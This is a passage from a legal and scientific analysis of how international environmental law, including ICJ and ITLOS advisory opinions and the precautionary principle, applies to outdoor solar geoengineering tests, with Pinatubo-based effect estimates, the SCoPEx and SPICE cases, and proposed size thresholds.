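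The Court came closest to addressing solar geoengineering when it discussed technology. It noted that sharing information reduces the chance that a measure against climate change will itself pose a risk of significant harm across borders. Where technologies pose further risks, it expects states to use them "with prudence and caution". Because the Court named no technology and was discussing use rather than testing, its statement adds little to the care that due diligence already requires for a test.

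Specialists disagree about how much the opinion matters for solar geoengineering. In SRM360's *What Does the International Court of Justice’s Climate Ruling Mean for SRM?*, Jan McDonald, a law professor at the University of Tasmania, says that the customary duties apply to the risks of solar geoengineering and that the duty to obtain scientific information arguably supports responsible research. Josh Horton of the University of Chicago sees little if any direct bearing. He argues that the climate treaties are about controlling greenhouse gases and that environmental law is based on the idea that protecting nature means interfering with it less. Julie Vinders of the consultancy Trilateral Research thinks the opinion is relevant, but says the Court did not address what it means for geoengineering research.

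Horton is right about the treaties. But his second point weakens his conclusion, because law based on distrust of interference with nature is directly relevant to outdoor tests. McDonald's point supports research in general more than outdoor tests, because a state can learn much about the risks from models, laboratory work and volcanic eruptions.

### The law of the sea

Fourteen months earlier, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2024) had advised a group of small island states on what the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires about greenhouse gases. The Tribunal found that these gases count as pollution of the marine environment once they enter the atmosphere. Parties to the Convention must take all necessary measures against this pollution. The standard of due diligence is "stringent" and can be stricter still where the pollution affects other states.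 The International Court of Justice later used the Tribunal's account of risk and cumulative effects.

The Tribunal said that a state may have jurisdiction over activities on ships and aircraft registered there. It also held that parties must keep pollution from spreading beyond the areas where they exercise sovereign rights, and that pollution includes potential as well as actual harmful effects. A state whose ship releases particles on the high seas must therefore consider harm to the open ocean, which the Commission's 2001 articles leave out. Seawater sprayed back over the sea would seldom count as pollution, but sulphur or a manufactured mineral would need closer assessment.

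An affected state could not simply invoke the stringent standard against a harmless test, because the Tribunal based that standard on the high risk of serious and irreversible harm from greenhouse gases. According to Columbia Law School's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion and Marine Geoengineering*, the Tribunal expressly mentioned methods that use the ocean to combat climate change in only one of the opinion's 441 paragraphs.

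### The 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere

The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) addresses geoengineering by name. Its twelve non-binding guidelines, with commentaries, took eight years to write. The Commission began the work on the understanding that it would not interfere with political negotiations or add new rules to existing treaties. It also left out the precautionary principle, so neither side in the dispute over precaution can cite the guidelines in its favor.

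Under Guideline 4, states must ensure that an EIA is carried out for proposed activities "likely to cause significant adverse impact on the atmosphere". The Commission acknowledged that the relevant precedents mainly concern harm from one state to another, but considered that a similar requirement exists for projects likely to harm the global atmosphere, such as intentional large-scale modification. These projects may carry a wider risk of severe damage than those that threaten only a neighbour, so the case for assessing them is, if anything, stronger. The Commission's position went somewhat beyond the cases decided at the time, but the Court's 2025 opinion has since strengthened its legal basis.

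The Commission expressly excluded activities whose impact is likely to be minor, which would include the one-kilogram balloon release. Read literally, "likely" would also exclude an activity with a small chance of causing a disaster, which the 2001 articles would cover. The Commission took the word from the Rio Declaration and gave no sign that it meant to relax its earlier standard, so a host state should apply the 2001 test.

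The Commission's Guideline 7 covers "intentional large-scale modification of the atmosphere", including stratospheric aerosols, cloud brightening, reflectors in space and carbon dioxide removal. Under the guideline, States should conduct such activities only with prudence and caution, and subject to any applicable rules, including those on EIAs. The Commission wrote that it did not seek to authorise or prohibit these activities and did not want to stifle innovation, but it did expect full disclosure.

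The International Law Commission took the phrase "prudence and caution" from orders of the Law of the Sea Tribunal, which had attached practical demands to it. In 2003, in a dispute about land reclamation around the Straits of Johor, the Tribunal said that prudence and caution required Malaysia and Singapore to set up ways to exchange information and assess the risks.

Guideline 7 covers activities "aimed at intentional large-scale modification", so whether it applies to a small test depends on the words "aimed at". A critic could argue that a one-kilogram release is aimed at eventual large-scale cooling if that is the purpose of the research programme behind it. The commentary makes this reading difficult, because the Commission confined the guideline to large-scale modification, and a release with no measurable effect modifies nothing. A very large experiment would be different, and the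 Commission quotes a 1963 warning from the World Meteorological Organization that states must reach "satisfactory international arrangements" before an experiment on large-scale weather modification.

### Whether precaution forbids outdoor tests

The precautionary principle is usually stated as it is in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration: if there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Court held in 2025 that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". ITLOS had already said much the same, even for cases where there is too little evidence to establish how likely or severe the harm would be.

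People on both sides of the geoengineering debate appeal to the precautionary principle. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) notes the irony that critics invoke precaution against geoengineering when its proponents first suggested it as a precaution. The UN *Brief of the Scientific Advisory Board* lists applying the principle as a key consideration and reports that some experts want a moratorium and others want more research.

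On 12 May 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper on solar geoengineering. De Richter (2026), in *UNEP*, posted a summary of its findings to a geoengineering mailing list. According to that summary, the agency concluded that current science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate response, but it wrote that "precaution does not mean paralysis" and recommended limited scientific inquiry under globally coordinated oversight. A year earlier, in *Solar Radiation Modification*, UNEP had accepted that small field studies might refine models, provided that researchers designed them carefully and governed them openly.

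The University of Amsterdam lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and eight colleagues replied that UNEP had inverted the precautionary principle. They argue that the principle restrains risky activities and cannot justify creating a risk in order to study it. They reject weighing the dangers of geoengineering against the dangers of warming, and see the latter as a reason to cut emissions. They also report that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters in a 2025 advisory opinion. On that basis, anyone who wants to develop solar geoengineering would have to show that it is safe and governable.

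In November 2026, Wewerinke-Singh and co-authors developed the case in the journal *Earth System Governance*. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, they argue that precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable, but that nobody can obtain this evidence safely for solar geoengineering. No small test can show its effects on the climate and ecosystems, and a test large enough to show them would impose the risks that researchers wanted to measure. They conclude that states should commit to no development, outdoor experiments or use, while leaving ordinary climate research unrestricted.

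This reasoning is persuasive for tests large enough to reveal the climate's response, but incomplete for a test with no measurable effect. In that case, only the test's own risks need to be acceptable, and evidence about a kilogram of mineral dust is easy to get. Such a test would reveal little about full-scale use. That is a good reason to doubt that its results could justify full-scale use, and perhaps a reason not to fund it, but it does not make the test dangerous. Reversing the burden of proof would not solve this problem, since the operator could meet that burden with a short calculation.

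The legal authorities are also weaker than the reply to UNEP suggests. The Law of the Sea Tribunal said that states breach their duty if they disregard risks or do not adequately account for them (in paragraph 242 of its opinion, not paragraph 257 as cited in the reply). Neither the Tribunal nor the International Court of Justice told states to halt every activity until somebody proves it safe. In its 2010 River Uruguay judgment, the Court declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. The Inter-American Court's opinion carries weight mainly in the Americas.

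Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues also argue that research builds momentum towards use. UNEP shares this worry, but the objection is political and probably falls outside the duty of prevention. Wewerinke-Singh's group also proposes a new international agreement in which states would promise not to allow outdoor experiments. This proposal makes more sense if the law does not already forbid these tests, although states do sometimes write existing law into treaties.

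Most of the specialists quoted in SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* defended research under proper governance. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana whose work UNEP cited, objected to UNEP's claim, in its report's subtitle, that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a "viable climate solution". He said that a lack of sufficient evidence to justify using a method is different from evidence that it does not work, and feared that African researchers would lose funding if people confused the two. Portia Adade Williams, who leads an African study of the subject, warned that without research, vulnerable regions might face decisions unprepared. Janos Pasztor, a former head of the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, pointed out that viability is partly a policy judgement.

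These arguments support doing research, but they do not establish that a given outdoor test is lawful. Jesse Reynolds, whose 2018 overview lists a host state's duties, holds that international law permits careful research. That fits the customary rules, which set out what a state must do before a risky activity but contain no general ban on experiments. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* takes a similar position on policy, accepting a moratorium on use but opposing one on research. It also counts three occasions since 2023 when African governments urged the world not to use these methods. A host state that dismissed those appeals would find it harder to show good faith if it later had to consult the same governments.

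The permissive view describes existing law better for a test with no measurable effect. But the host state still has to predict whether a test will have a measurable effect, and precaution governs how cautiously its officials do so. UNEP's formula does not settle the matter either, because it recommends globally coordinated oversight that no test could yet have. The agency observed in 2025 that no agreed multilateral institutions govern this research.

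Suppose the best estimate for three months of cloud spraying is a 0.2 per cent loss of rainfall across the border, but credible models give losses of up to 6 per cent. The 6 per cent figure is a plausible indication of risk, so a state would breach its duty if it ignored that figure and skipped the EIA on the basis of the best estimate alone. For the kilogram of dust, even the most pessimistic credible assumptions give an effect too small to detect, so an official can apply precaution in full and still approve the flight.

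### Three readings of prevention

This dispute is part of a broader question about what the duty of prevention requires of states when a technology is new. On the strictest reading, states must give up a technology that nobody can use without significant harm to other countries, as they have given up chemical and biological weapons by treaty. Under a middle reading, they may develop it if they first meet conditions such as an environmental impact assessment, openness and caution. On the loosest reading, a state may go ahead with a technology it expects to do harm, as long as it takes reasonable steps to limit the side effects and deals with the damage.

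The loosest reading has some support in the 2001 articles, which require states to prevent significant harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof", but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that actively took part in something cannot have met a duty to prevent it. Genocide is a very different subject, but the same reasoning applies to a government that knowingly causes significant harm abroad. ITLOS also warned against assuming that due diligence demands less effort than a duty to achieve a result.

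None of the three readings prohibits a test with no measurable effect, because each depends on harm or the risk of it. The strictest reading would prohibit the test only if its ban on using a harmful technology also covered every step in developing it. States have sometimes agreed to such a broad ban by treaty, but customary law does not clearly require it.

The readings differ more as tests get larger. On the strictest reading, a release large enough to cool the Earth measurably would be unlawful if significant harm abroad were unavoidable. On the middle reading, the host state would have to assess the effects worldwide and consult other states before starting. According to the summary that de Richter posted, UNEP found that modelling remains "poorly equipped to predict real-world outcomes". A government relying on such models could hardly rule out significant harm from a test of that size,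 so in practice the middle reading would also prevent the test.

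## Working out how large a test's effects would be

An official can often tell from a short calculation whether a test could measurably affect another state. The applicant should state the material and its mass, the release height, the area the plume or treated clouds will cover, and the length and number of runs. These figures are enough for a first estimate of the change in sunlight, the ozone loss, the amount of material that falls to the ground, and the time the plume takes to reach a border.

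Some applicants give the mass of sulphur as pure sulphur, and others give it as sulphur dioxide or sulphuric acid. One kilogram of sulphur makes 2 kilograms of sulphur dioxide or about 3 kilograms of sulphuric acid, so an official who confuses these measures can be wrong by a factor of about three.

### Scaling down from Pinatubo

Scientists express the effect on sunlight as radiative forcing, the change a factor causes in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. They usually use the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines for comparison. Its sulphur dioxide turned into a haze of sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.4 °C, according to *Tracing the impacts of Mount Pinatubo eruption on regional climate* (2024).

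The calculation needs the mass of gas and the forcing it produced. *Detecting Volcanism on Extrasolar Planets* (2010), which uses Pinatubo as its baseline, puts the mass at 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, give or take 2 million. *The role of tropical volcanic eruptions in exacerbating Indian droughts* gives a cooling of about 4.5 watts per square metre between 40° south and 40° north. That belt covers 64 per cent of the Earth's surface, so even with no effect outside it, the worldwide average would have been about 2.9. Taking that as the peak, and assuming that half the gas gives half the forcing, the formula is:

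forcing = 2.9 × (tonnes of sulphur dioxide ÷ 17,000,000)

The table applies this scaling to four releases. The ozone figures are scaled in the same way from the ozone loss after Pinatubo, and the figures in the last column are for sulphur spread evenly over the globe.

| Sulphur dioxide released | Average cooling worldwide (watts per square metre) | Ozone loss (per cent) | Sulphur falling on each square kilometre |
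|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 0.00000000017 | 0.00000000015 | 1 microgram |
| 1 tonne | 0.00000017 | 0.00000015 | 1 milligram |
| 1,000 tonnes | 0.00017 | 0.00015 | 1 gram |
| 100,000 tonnes | 0.017 | 0.015 | 100 grams |

*Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) puts the natural year-to-year variation in the sunlight the Earth reflects at about 0.2 watts per square metre. The largest release in the table would cause a change less than a tenth as large, and a release of 1,000 tonnes would cause one less than a thousandth as large.

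Both starting figures are uncertain. *Revisiting the hemispheric asymmetry in midlatitude ozone changes* gives a range of 14 to 20 million tonnes for the gas, and the forcing outside the belt was certainly more than zero. If we take the most pessimistic combination, 14 million tonnes and 4.5 watts everywhere, each tonne would have nearly twice the effect shown in the table. This makes no practical difference for a kilogram, but for 100,000 tonnes an official should carry both figures through the calculation.

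A fresh plume covers only a small part of the Earth, so the forcing beneath it is much stronger than the global average. The forcing beneath the plume equals the global average multiplied by the Earth's area, 510 million square kilometres, and divided by the plume's area. Two kilograms of sulphur dioxide over 10 square kilometres give about 0.017 watts per square metre. Keith and his co-authors estimated 0.01 to 0.1 for a balloon test with the same amount of sulphur over the same area. For 1,000 tonnes over a million square kilometres, the method gives 0.09 and they estimated 0.2. Agreement within a factor of a few is good enough for screening when the effect is thousands of times too small to matter, but not when it is close to mattering.

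### Ozone, fallout and drift

Chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of the acid droplets and turn into forms that destroy ozone. *Revisiting the hemispheric asymmetry in midlatitude ozone changes* reports that satellites recorded a 2 to 3 per cent fall in ozone between 60° south and 60° north after the Pinatubo eruption. The table uses 2.5 per cent.

The column for ozone loss is less reliable than the one for forcing. The loss depends on how much chlorine and bromine the air contains as well as on the droplets, according to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*. Dykema, Keith and colleagues (2014), in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, add that the reactions are extremely sensitive to temperature, water vapour and the surface area of the droplets. An official should therefore allow a wide margin. Even if the damage were a hundred times what scaling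 predicts, one tonne would destroy only 0.000015 per cent of the ozone.

Material released into the stratosphere falls slowly and over a wide area. *Sources of plutonium in the atmosphere and stratosphere-troposphere mixing* puts the time Pinatubo's droplets stayed there at about 13 months. The fallout will be uneven, but if all the sulphur from a 1,000-tonne release fell on one per cent of the Earth's surface, each square kilometre would still get only 100 grams on average.

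Sea salt falls much closer to the source, so the official should divide its mass by the area downwind. Suppose a coastal station sprays a tonne of salt a day for 90 days, and all of it lands on 1,000 square kilometres. That is 90 kilograms per square kilometre, or less than a tenth of a gram per square metre. Breaking waves normally leave more than that on an exposed coast.

The time a plume takes to drift to a border is roughly the distance divided by the wind speed. Dykema and colleagues give summer winds of 2 to 7 metres per second at 18 to 23 kilometres above the United States. At those speeds, a plume would travel 170 to 600 kilometres in a day and reach a border 300 kilometres downwind in 12 to 42 hours. Pinatubo's plume went round the world in about 15 days. *Spatio-temporal Multivariate Cluster Evolution Analysis for Detecting and Tracking Climate Impacts* (2024) reports that it reached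 the poles after about six months. An official may as well assume that anything left in the stratosphere for more than a few days will cross a border, and estimate how dilute it will be by then.

### Where the scaling fails

In the simulations in *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (2024), the haze thickened almost in proportion to the sulphur dioxide, but less so as eruptions grew, and each additional tonne added less cooling. Scaling up proportionally from Pinatubo to a much larger release would therefore overestimate the cooling.

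The effects of a release of any size depend on droplet size. Smaller droplets stay in the air longer and reflect more sunlight for the same mass of sulphate, but they also offer more surface for the reactions that destroy ozone. A nozzle designed to produce fine droplets might therefore cause more cooling per tonne than the Pinatubo eruption did, and more ozone loss as well.

The part of Pinatubo's gas that never reached the stratosphere soon reacted with water and disappeared from the air, so the formula does not apply to a release one kilometre up. The formula also describes only a single burst. If a release continues for years, the forcing depends on how much is aloft at any one time, which is roughly the amount released in 13 months.

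Volcanic eruptions cannot be used to estimate the effects of tests on clouds. The effect of a sea salt spray depends on whether there are suitable clouds and how they respond, and Keith and colleagues warn that a change in brightness can rearrange the clouds in ways that matter more than the original change. Other materials also need their own estimates. One proposal in Keith and colleagues' collection would seed high, thin ice clouds with 30 grams of bismuth triiodide. They expected a forcing of 1 to 10 watts per square metre over 100 square kilometres, which is around a hundred times the local forcing they expected from a kilogram of sulphur, across an area ten times as large.

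### The Harvard balloon test

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard plan to study how sulphuric acid droplets grow and affect ozone. In the 2014 design by Dykema and colleagues, a balloon would carry instruments and propellers to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. The propellers' wake would mix the acid into a plume a kilometre long and about 100 metres in radius. The balloon would then take the instruments back through the plume for more than a day.

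Each test flight needed less than a kilogram of acid, with a baseline of half a kilogram. An airliner emits about 180 kilograms on a six-hour transatlantic flight, or one kilogram every two minutes. This comparison slightly understates the test's effect, because particles last longer at 20 kilometres than at the height where airliners fly. Even if they lasted 50 times as long, the test would match only 100 minutes of a single flight. The Pinatubo formula gives a worldwide forcing of about one ten-billionth of a watt per square metre for a kilogram of acid.

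The chemistry inside the plume would have changed a great deal. The researchers' model predicted that chlorine monoxide, which destroys ozone, would rise by 45 per cent in the first eight hours, even under the milder conditions they considered. But the plume would have filled only 0.03 cubic kilometres, the volume of a cube about 300 metres on each side.

The team later planned to use 100 grams to 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, according to SRM360's *SCoPEx*. It never released any. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, was to test only the balloon and its equipment. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the experiment, promised that this flight would carry no system for releasing particles. On the later science flights, the balloon would have carried a 600-kilogram payload, which would have been a greater physical risk than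 the particles.

The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the region, opposed the flight. In a letter quoted by Frumkin and Peng in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, the council called the plan "a real moral hazard" and saw no acceptable reason to carry it out in Sweden or anywhere else. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, then suspended the flight, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. SRM360 attributes the decision to the Swedish government, perhaps because the state owns the company.

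Harvard had set up an independent committee to oversee the project. According to the closing statement of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), the researchers told it in late 2023 that they meant to suspend the experiment. Harvard announced the end in March 2024. Nobody had found that releasing a kilogram of particles would harm anyone, but David Keith, who had started the project with Frank Keutsch and had since moved to Chicago, said that critical press coverage and pressure from activists had made it hard to go ahead. He thought people had exaggerated the test's importance. The Saami Council welcomed the decision and repeated its concerns about ethics and governance.

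### The British water spray

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned an even milder test, which would have caused no forcing. Its engineers wanted to pump water up a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre above a deserted field, to see how the balloon and hose behaved in the wind. Matt Watson, who led the project, gives the amount of water as 150 litres, or two baths, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012).

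The team called the test off in May 2012. Watson gave three reasons, stressing that they were his own views. No international agreement governed such tests, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration of the technology was premature. Someone had also filed a patent application for the delivery system before the project began, and most of the team had learned of it only a year into the work. Finally, he said that resolving the patent issue and consulting the public would take so long that the results would no longer be useful to the project. His colleague Hugh Hunt added that the research council that paid for SPICE had made the test conditional on its approval and never gave it. The engineers flew kites instead, without water.

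In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe (2015) argues that SPICE shows the weakness of rules that exempt tests because they are physically small. Everyone involved agreed that the water was harmless, but they disagreed about where the research might lead and who would control it. Stilgoe is right that an estimate of physical effects could not have settled that dispute. But it would have settled the legal question of screening, because two baths of water in a field in Britain pose no risk of significant harm to a neighbouring country such as France.

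### The range of tests in 2014

Keith and his co-authors held a workshop at Harvard in March 2014 because critics and supporters of testing seemed to have very different experiments in mind. They asked scientists to propose tests as if the ordinary rules for atmospheric research applied, and later added a large cloud test from earlier literature. Keith helped develop SCoPEx, one of the tests on the list. The figures are still useful, whatever one thinks of the proposals.

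| Test | Material and mass | Area (square kilometres) | Duration | Peak local forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx | 1 kg of sulphur, under 100 kg of water | 10 | 4 runs of 1 week | 0.01–0.1 |
| Water spray from a balloon, after SPICE | 1 kg of water | 10 | 2 weeks | None |
| Seeding of high ice clouds | 30 g of bismuth triiodide | 100 | 4 runs of 1 week | 1–10 |
| Cloud brightening from the coast | Sea salt, mass uncertain | 100 | 4 runs of 2 weeks | 0.1–5 |
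| Cloud brightening from one ship | Sea salt, mass uncertain | 100 | 4 runs of 4 weeks | 5–50 |
| Cloud brightening from several ships | Sea salt, mass uncertain | 40,000 | 4 runs of 4 weeks | 50–100 |
| Sulphuric acid released from aircraft | 500 tonnes of sulphur | 1,000,000 | 6 months | 0.2 |
| Test of the climate's response | 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year, or cloud brightening | The whole Earth | 10 years | 0.5 |

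A ninth entry, a study of particles from volcanoes and small releases from aircraft, had no settled area or duration.

Most of the proposals did not include a way to measure the forcing the tests would produce, and some did not explain why the researchers could not learn the same thing in a laboratory or by watching natural clouds. Keith and colleagues acknowledged both faults.

### Why forcing is not a measure of harm

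The cloud tests in the table have by far the highest local forcing, and the global test has one of the lowest. To compare the tests overall, Keith and colleagues multiplied each test's forcing by its area and duration to get an amount of energy. The test of the climate's response comes to 8 × 10²² joules, roughly 30 billion times as much as SCoPEx.

This measure suits effects on the global climate, but it can badly mislead people who live near a test. The aircraft test comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, some 65 times the single ship's total. (Keith and colleagues print a figure four times higher than their own inputs give.) Someone living under the plume, however, cares about the forcing overhead and how long it lasts, and the product of those two is about 150 times as large for the ship as for the aircraft. The real gap would be smaller, because cloud forcing rarely stays at its peak, but the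 ship's local effect is still larger.

Forcing also leaves out effects unrelated to sunlight. A poisonous powder or a falling gondola could do harm while reflecting almost no light. Nor can officials predict changes in rainfall from the forcing, even when it is large. Scientists believe that Pinatubo reduced rainfall in some places, but dividing that loss by the tonnes of gas released would not give a reliable figure for a particular valley. The screening record therefore needs separate lines for ozone loss, fallout and rainfall across the border, next to the forcing.

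### The 2026 typologies

Two groups of scientists have since tried to sort tests more finely than into "small" and "large". Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, identify six tests of stratospheric aerosol injection, five of marine cloud brightening and three that would thin cirrus or mixed-phase clouds, the latter made of ice and supercooled water. They place tests in three phases:

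- Near-phase tests are feasible now, both technically and under existing regulations.
- Intermediate-phase tests are technically feasible but would probably cross a regulatory threshold.
- Distant-phase tests are plausible but would need a comprehensive review and new forms of governance.

The phases reflect both a test's size and how it fits the law, and the legal analysis concentrates on the European Union. Officials elsewhere cannot simply copy them, because a test that is intermediate in one country might be near-phase in another with looser rules. Customary law does not vary between countries in this way. The middle phase is the most useful part of the scheme, since Redmond Roche and colleagues think many scientifically valuable tests fall there, while governance for them is underdeveloped.

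*Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) defines the scale of a test by its extent, duration and the energy change it causes. The mass of salt does not determine the stage. SilverLining, an organisation that supports this kind of research, describes six stages in its summary, *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research*.

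| Stage | What the researchers do | Extent or duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Follow salt particles just after they leave the sprayer | A few hundred metres downwind |
| II | Follow them as they spread on the way to the clouds | A few kilometres |
| III | Brighten cloud with a single, intermittent plume | Each bright track lasts a few hours |
| IV | Run several plumes at once to see how they interact | Several neighbouring tracks |
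| V | Keep one track going in varying weather | Weeks or months |
| VI | Run many plumes over a region | About 100 by 100 kilometres |

Before each larger stage, researchers would have to stop and decide whether the results so far justified going on, given the physical and social risks. SPICE had such a checkpoint, and it worked in the sense that the test did not happen.

SilverLining says even Stage VI should stay below the level that measurably affects regional or global temperature or weather. An area of 10,000 square kilometres is only a quarter the size of the largest cloud test in the 2014 table. But staying below that level is a design goal, and a neighbouring state would want the numbers for its own territory. Barros (2026), an editor of the journal that published the framework, notes that the studies the framework covers include monitoring for harmful side effects such as regional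 changes in temperature or rainfall. A permit for Stage V or VI near a border should at least require this monitoring on both sides, if the neighbour agrees.

### Large enough to detect, small enough to be harmless

To detect a response of the climate, researchers might need a forcing of around 0.1 watts per square metre worldwide, sustained for a decade, according to Keith and colleagues. A rough calculation shows why it would take a decade. If the natural variation of 0.2 watts is random from year to year, the signal is half the size of the noise after one year. Averaging over ten years divides the noise by the square root of ten, to about 0.06 watts, which makes the signal 1.6 times the size of the noise. A steady forcing of 0.017 watts, the figure for 100,000 tonnes, would need about 350 years to stand out as clearly.

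By the Pinatubo formula, a decade-long test that held a forcing of 0.1 watts per square metre would take about 540,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The total would be nearly a third of what the volcano released. Keith and colleagues would want some form of international governance in place before such a test.

Stilgoe recounts a dispute about whether solar geoengineering can be tested without full-scale use. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that it can't, because natural variation would hide the effects of anything smaller. Others replied that researchers could get results from a smaller forcing if they increased and varied it carefully. Natural variation is a serious obstacle. *Climate change modulates the stratospheric volcanic sulfate aerosol lifecycle and radiative forcing* finds that the forcing from a single moderate eruption is hard to detect. On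 either view, a host state would be dealing with a test far too big to pass screening. The test's purpose would be to find unexpected effects, so nobody could rule them out beforehand.

Small tests avoid this problem by measuring local differences. SCoPEx would have compared the air inside its plume with the air just outside, a comparison in which a 45 per cent change in one chemical is easy to see. Keith and colleagues say that most of the uncertainty about how ozone would react to a new kind of particle comes from small-scale processes, so a harmless test can reduce it. Clouds are more difficult to study because they respond over tens of kilometres and differently from day to day, which pushes researchers towards larger and longer tests.

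A test can also do harm even if its effects are too small to show up in the records. Suppose seasonal rainfall across the border typically varies by 30 per cent from year to year, and months of spraying cut it by 6 per cent. Detecting that loss at twice the level of the noise would take about 100 seasons of records, but farmers with little water to spare could lose part of a crop in the first season. So when an applicant reports that an earlier trial found no change in rainfall, the official should ask how large a change the trial could have detected.

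## Proposed size limits for exempt tests

Under customary law, whether a test triggers the duties to assess, notify and consult depends on a standard of significant harm, which officials must apply to each test. There is no limit in kilograms or watts below which a test is exempt. To make the officials' task easier, scientists and lawyers have proposed size limits, though none is law. A test would be exempt from a duty if its release or effect fell below a set level, called a "de minimis threshold" in legal language.

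A government may still set a size limit in its own rules, and there is a decent case for one because researchers would know in advance what they had to submit and officials could spend their time on the tests that matter. But a domestic limit does not change what the host state owes its neighbours. If a test below the limit carried a risk of significant harm abroad, the state would still have to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA), just as Costa Rica should have done for its road despite the exemption in its own law.

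### The search for a number

In *Geoengineering the Climate* (2009), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called for a code of practice for research that would include a size limit. The next year it set up the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative with an American environmental group and an academy of scientists from developing countries. The initiative's 2011 report, *Solar radiation management*, sorted research into categories from indoor studies to full deployment. Participants in the initiative broadly accepted that riskier research needs stricter control, but did not agree on a number to separate small field trials from large ones.

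In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, Parson and Keith (2013) complained that this initiative and several similar projects had never defined "small" and "large". Edward Parson is a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and David Keith was then developing the Harvard balloon test. They blamed the deadlock on some campaigners and a few scientists who wanted strict control of all geoengineering research or all field tests, however tiny, and on many researchers who quietly wanted no new controls.

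Parson and Keith thought reckless projects strengthened the first camp. In 2012 a company funded by a Haida village spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean west of British Columbia, hoping to revive salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. The Canadian authorities apparently did not know about it.

They proposed two limits for solar geoengineering, both expressed as radiative forcing averaged over the whole Earth and a full year:

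- Above about 0.01 watts per square metre, there would be a moratorium. Scientists would promise not to carry out such tests, and governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them.
- Below about 0.000001 watts per square metre, research could go ahead under modest conditions. Researchers would announce their plans in a public register, publish the results promptly and follow environmental, health and safety rules that were the same everywhere, so that nobody could shop for a lax country.

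Parson and Keith offered both figures as illustrations and thought that research funders and regulators could start by coordinating informally, without a treaty. They said nothing about tests between the two limits, which differ by a factor of 10,000, because they expected such tests to have little scientific value. Our World's *Geoengineering* objected that Parson and Keith had not supported their claim that only the two extremes needed urgent action.

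They also wrote that geoengineering outside national territory fell under no international legal control. That overlooks the customary duty of prevention, which applies there too. Jinnah and Dove (2025) likewise argue in *Solar radiation management* that the field has more governance than it is reputed to have.

### The limits in tonnes

An applicant will usually know the mass of the release, so an official needs the two limits in tonnes. Turning round the Pinatubo formula gives:

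tonnes of sulphur dioxide = forcing × 17,000,000 ÷ 2.9

The lower limit comes to about 6 tonnes in a single release and the upper limit to about 59,000 tonnes. These figures assume the peak forcing lasts all year. If the droplets stay up for 13 months on average, the forcing over the first year averages about 65 per cent of its peak, which raises the limits to 9 and 90,000 tonnes. Using the most pessimistic figures for Pinatubo without this correction lowers them to 3 and 31,000 tonnes. A government that adopted a forcing limit would therefore also have to prescribe how to convert it to tonnes, or applicants would choose the most generous conversion.

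In Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013), Parson described the upper limit as about the smallest change that a decade or so of monitoring could detect. A year later, Keith and his co-authors suggested that a decade-long test might need ten times that forcing. With the natural variation they assumed, a forcing of 0.01 watts would take about 1,000 years to detect as clearly. The upper limit is therefore more cautious than Parson and Keith made it sound, at least for effects on the global climate.

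In *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed stricter limits. No single experiment should release more than 1,000 kilograms of material or cool the Earth by more than 0.0000001 °C, and all experiments worldwide should together stay below ten times those amounts in a year. The committee set the temperature limit at a hundredth of what instruments can detect and assumed that researchers would run no more than ten experiments a year. For comparison, it noted that an aircraft in difficulty may dump up to 53,000 kilograms of fuel, and that Americans set off more than 100 million kilograms of fireworks in 2017.

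| Proposed limit | Sulphur dioxide | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parson and Keith, lower | About 6 tonnes (3 to 9) | Smaller tests may proceed under modest conditions |
| Parson and Keith, upper | About 59,000 tonnes (31,000 to 90,000) | Moratorium on larger tests |
| National Academies, one experiment | 1 tonne | No larger test until a review sets new limits |
| National Academies, all experiments in a year | 10 tonnes | Ceiling for the whole world |

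The Academies' limits cap the size of tests but do not exempt smaller ones. A test below the limits would still need an impact assessment and a permit, so applicants cannot correctly cite the Academies as support for skipping an assessment. Officials would weigh each test's scientific value and local effects case by case. The mass limit also assumes a fairly inert material of low toxicity.

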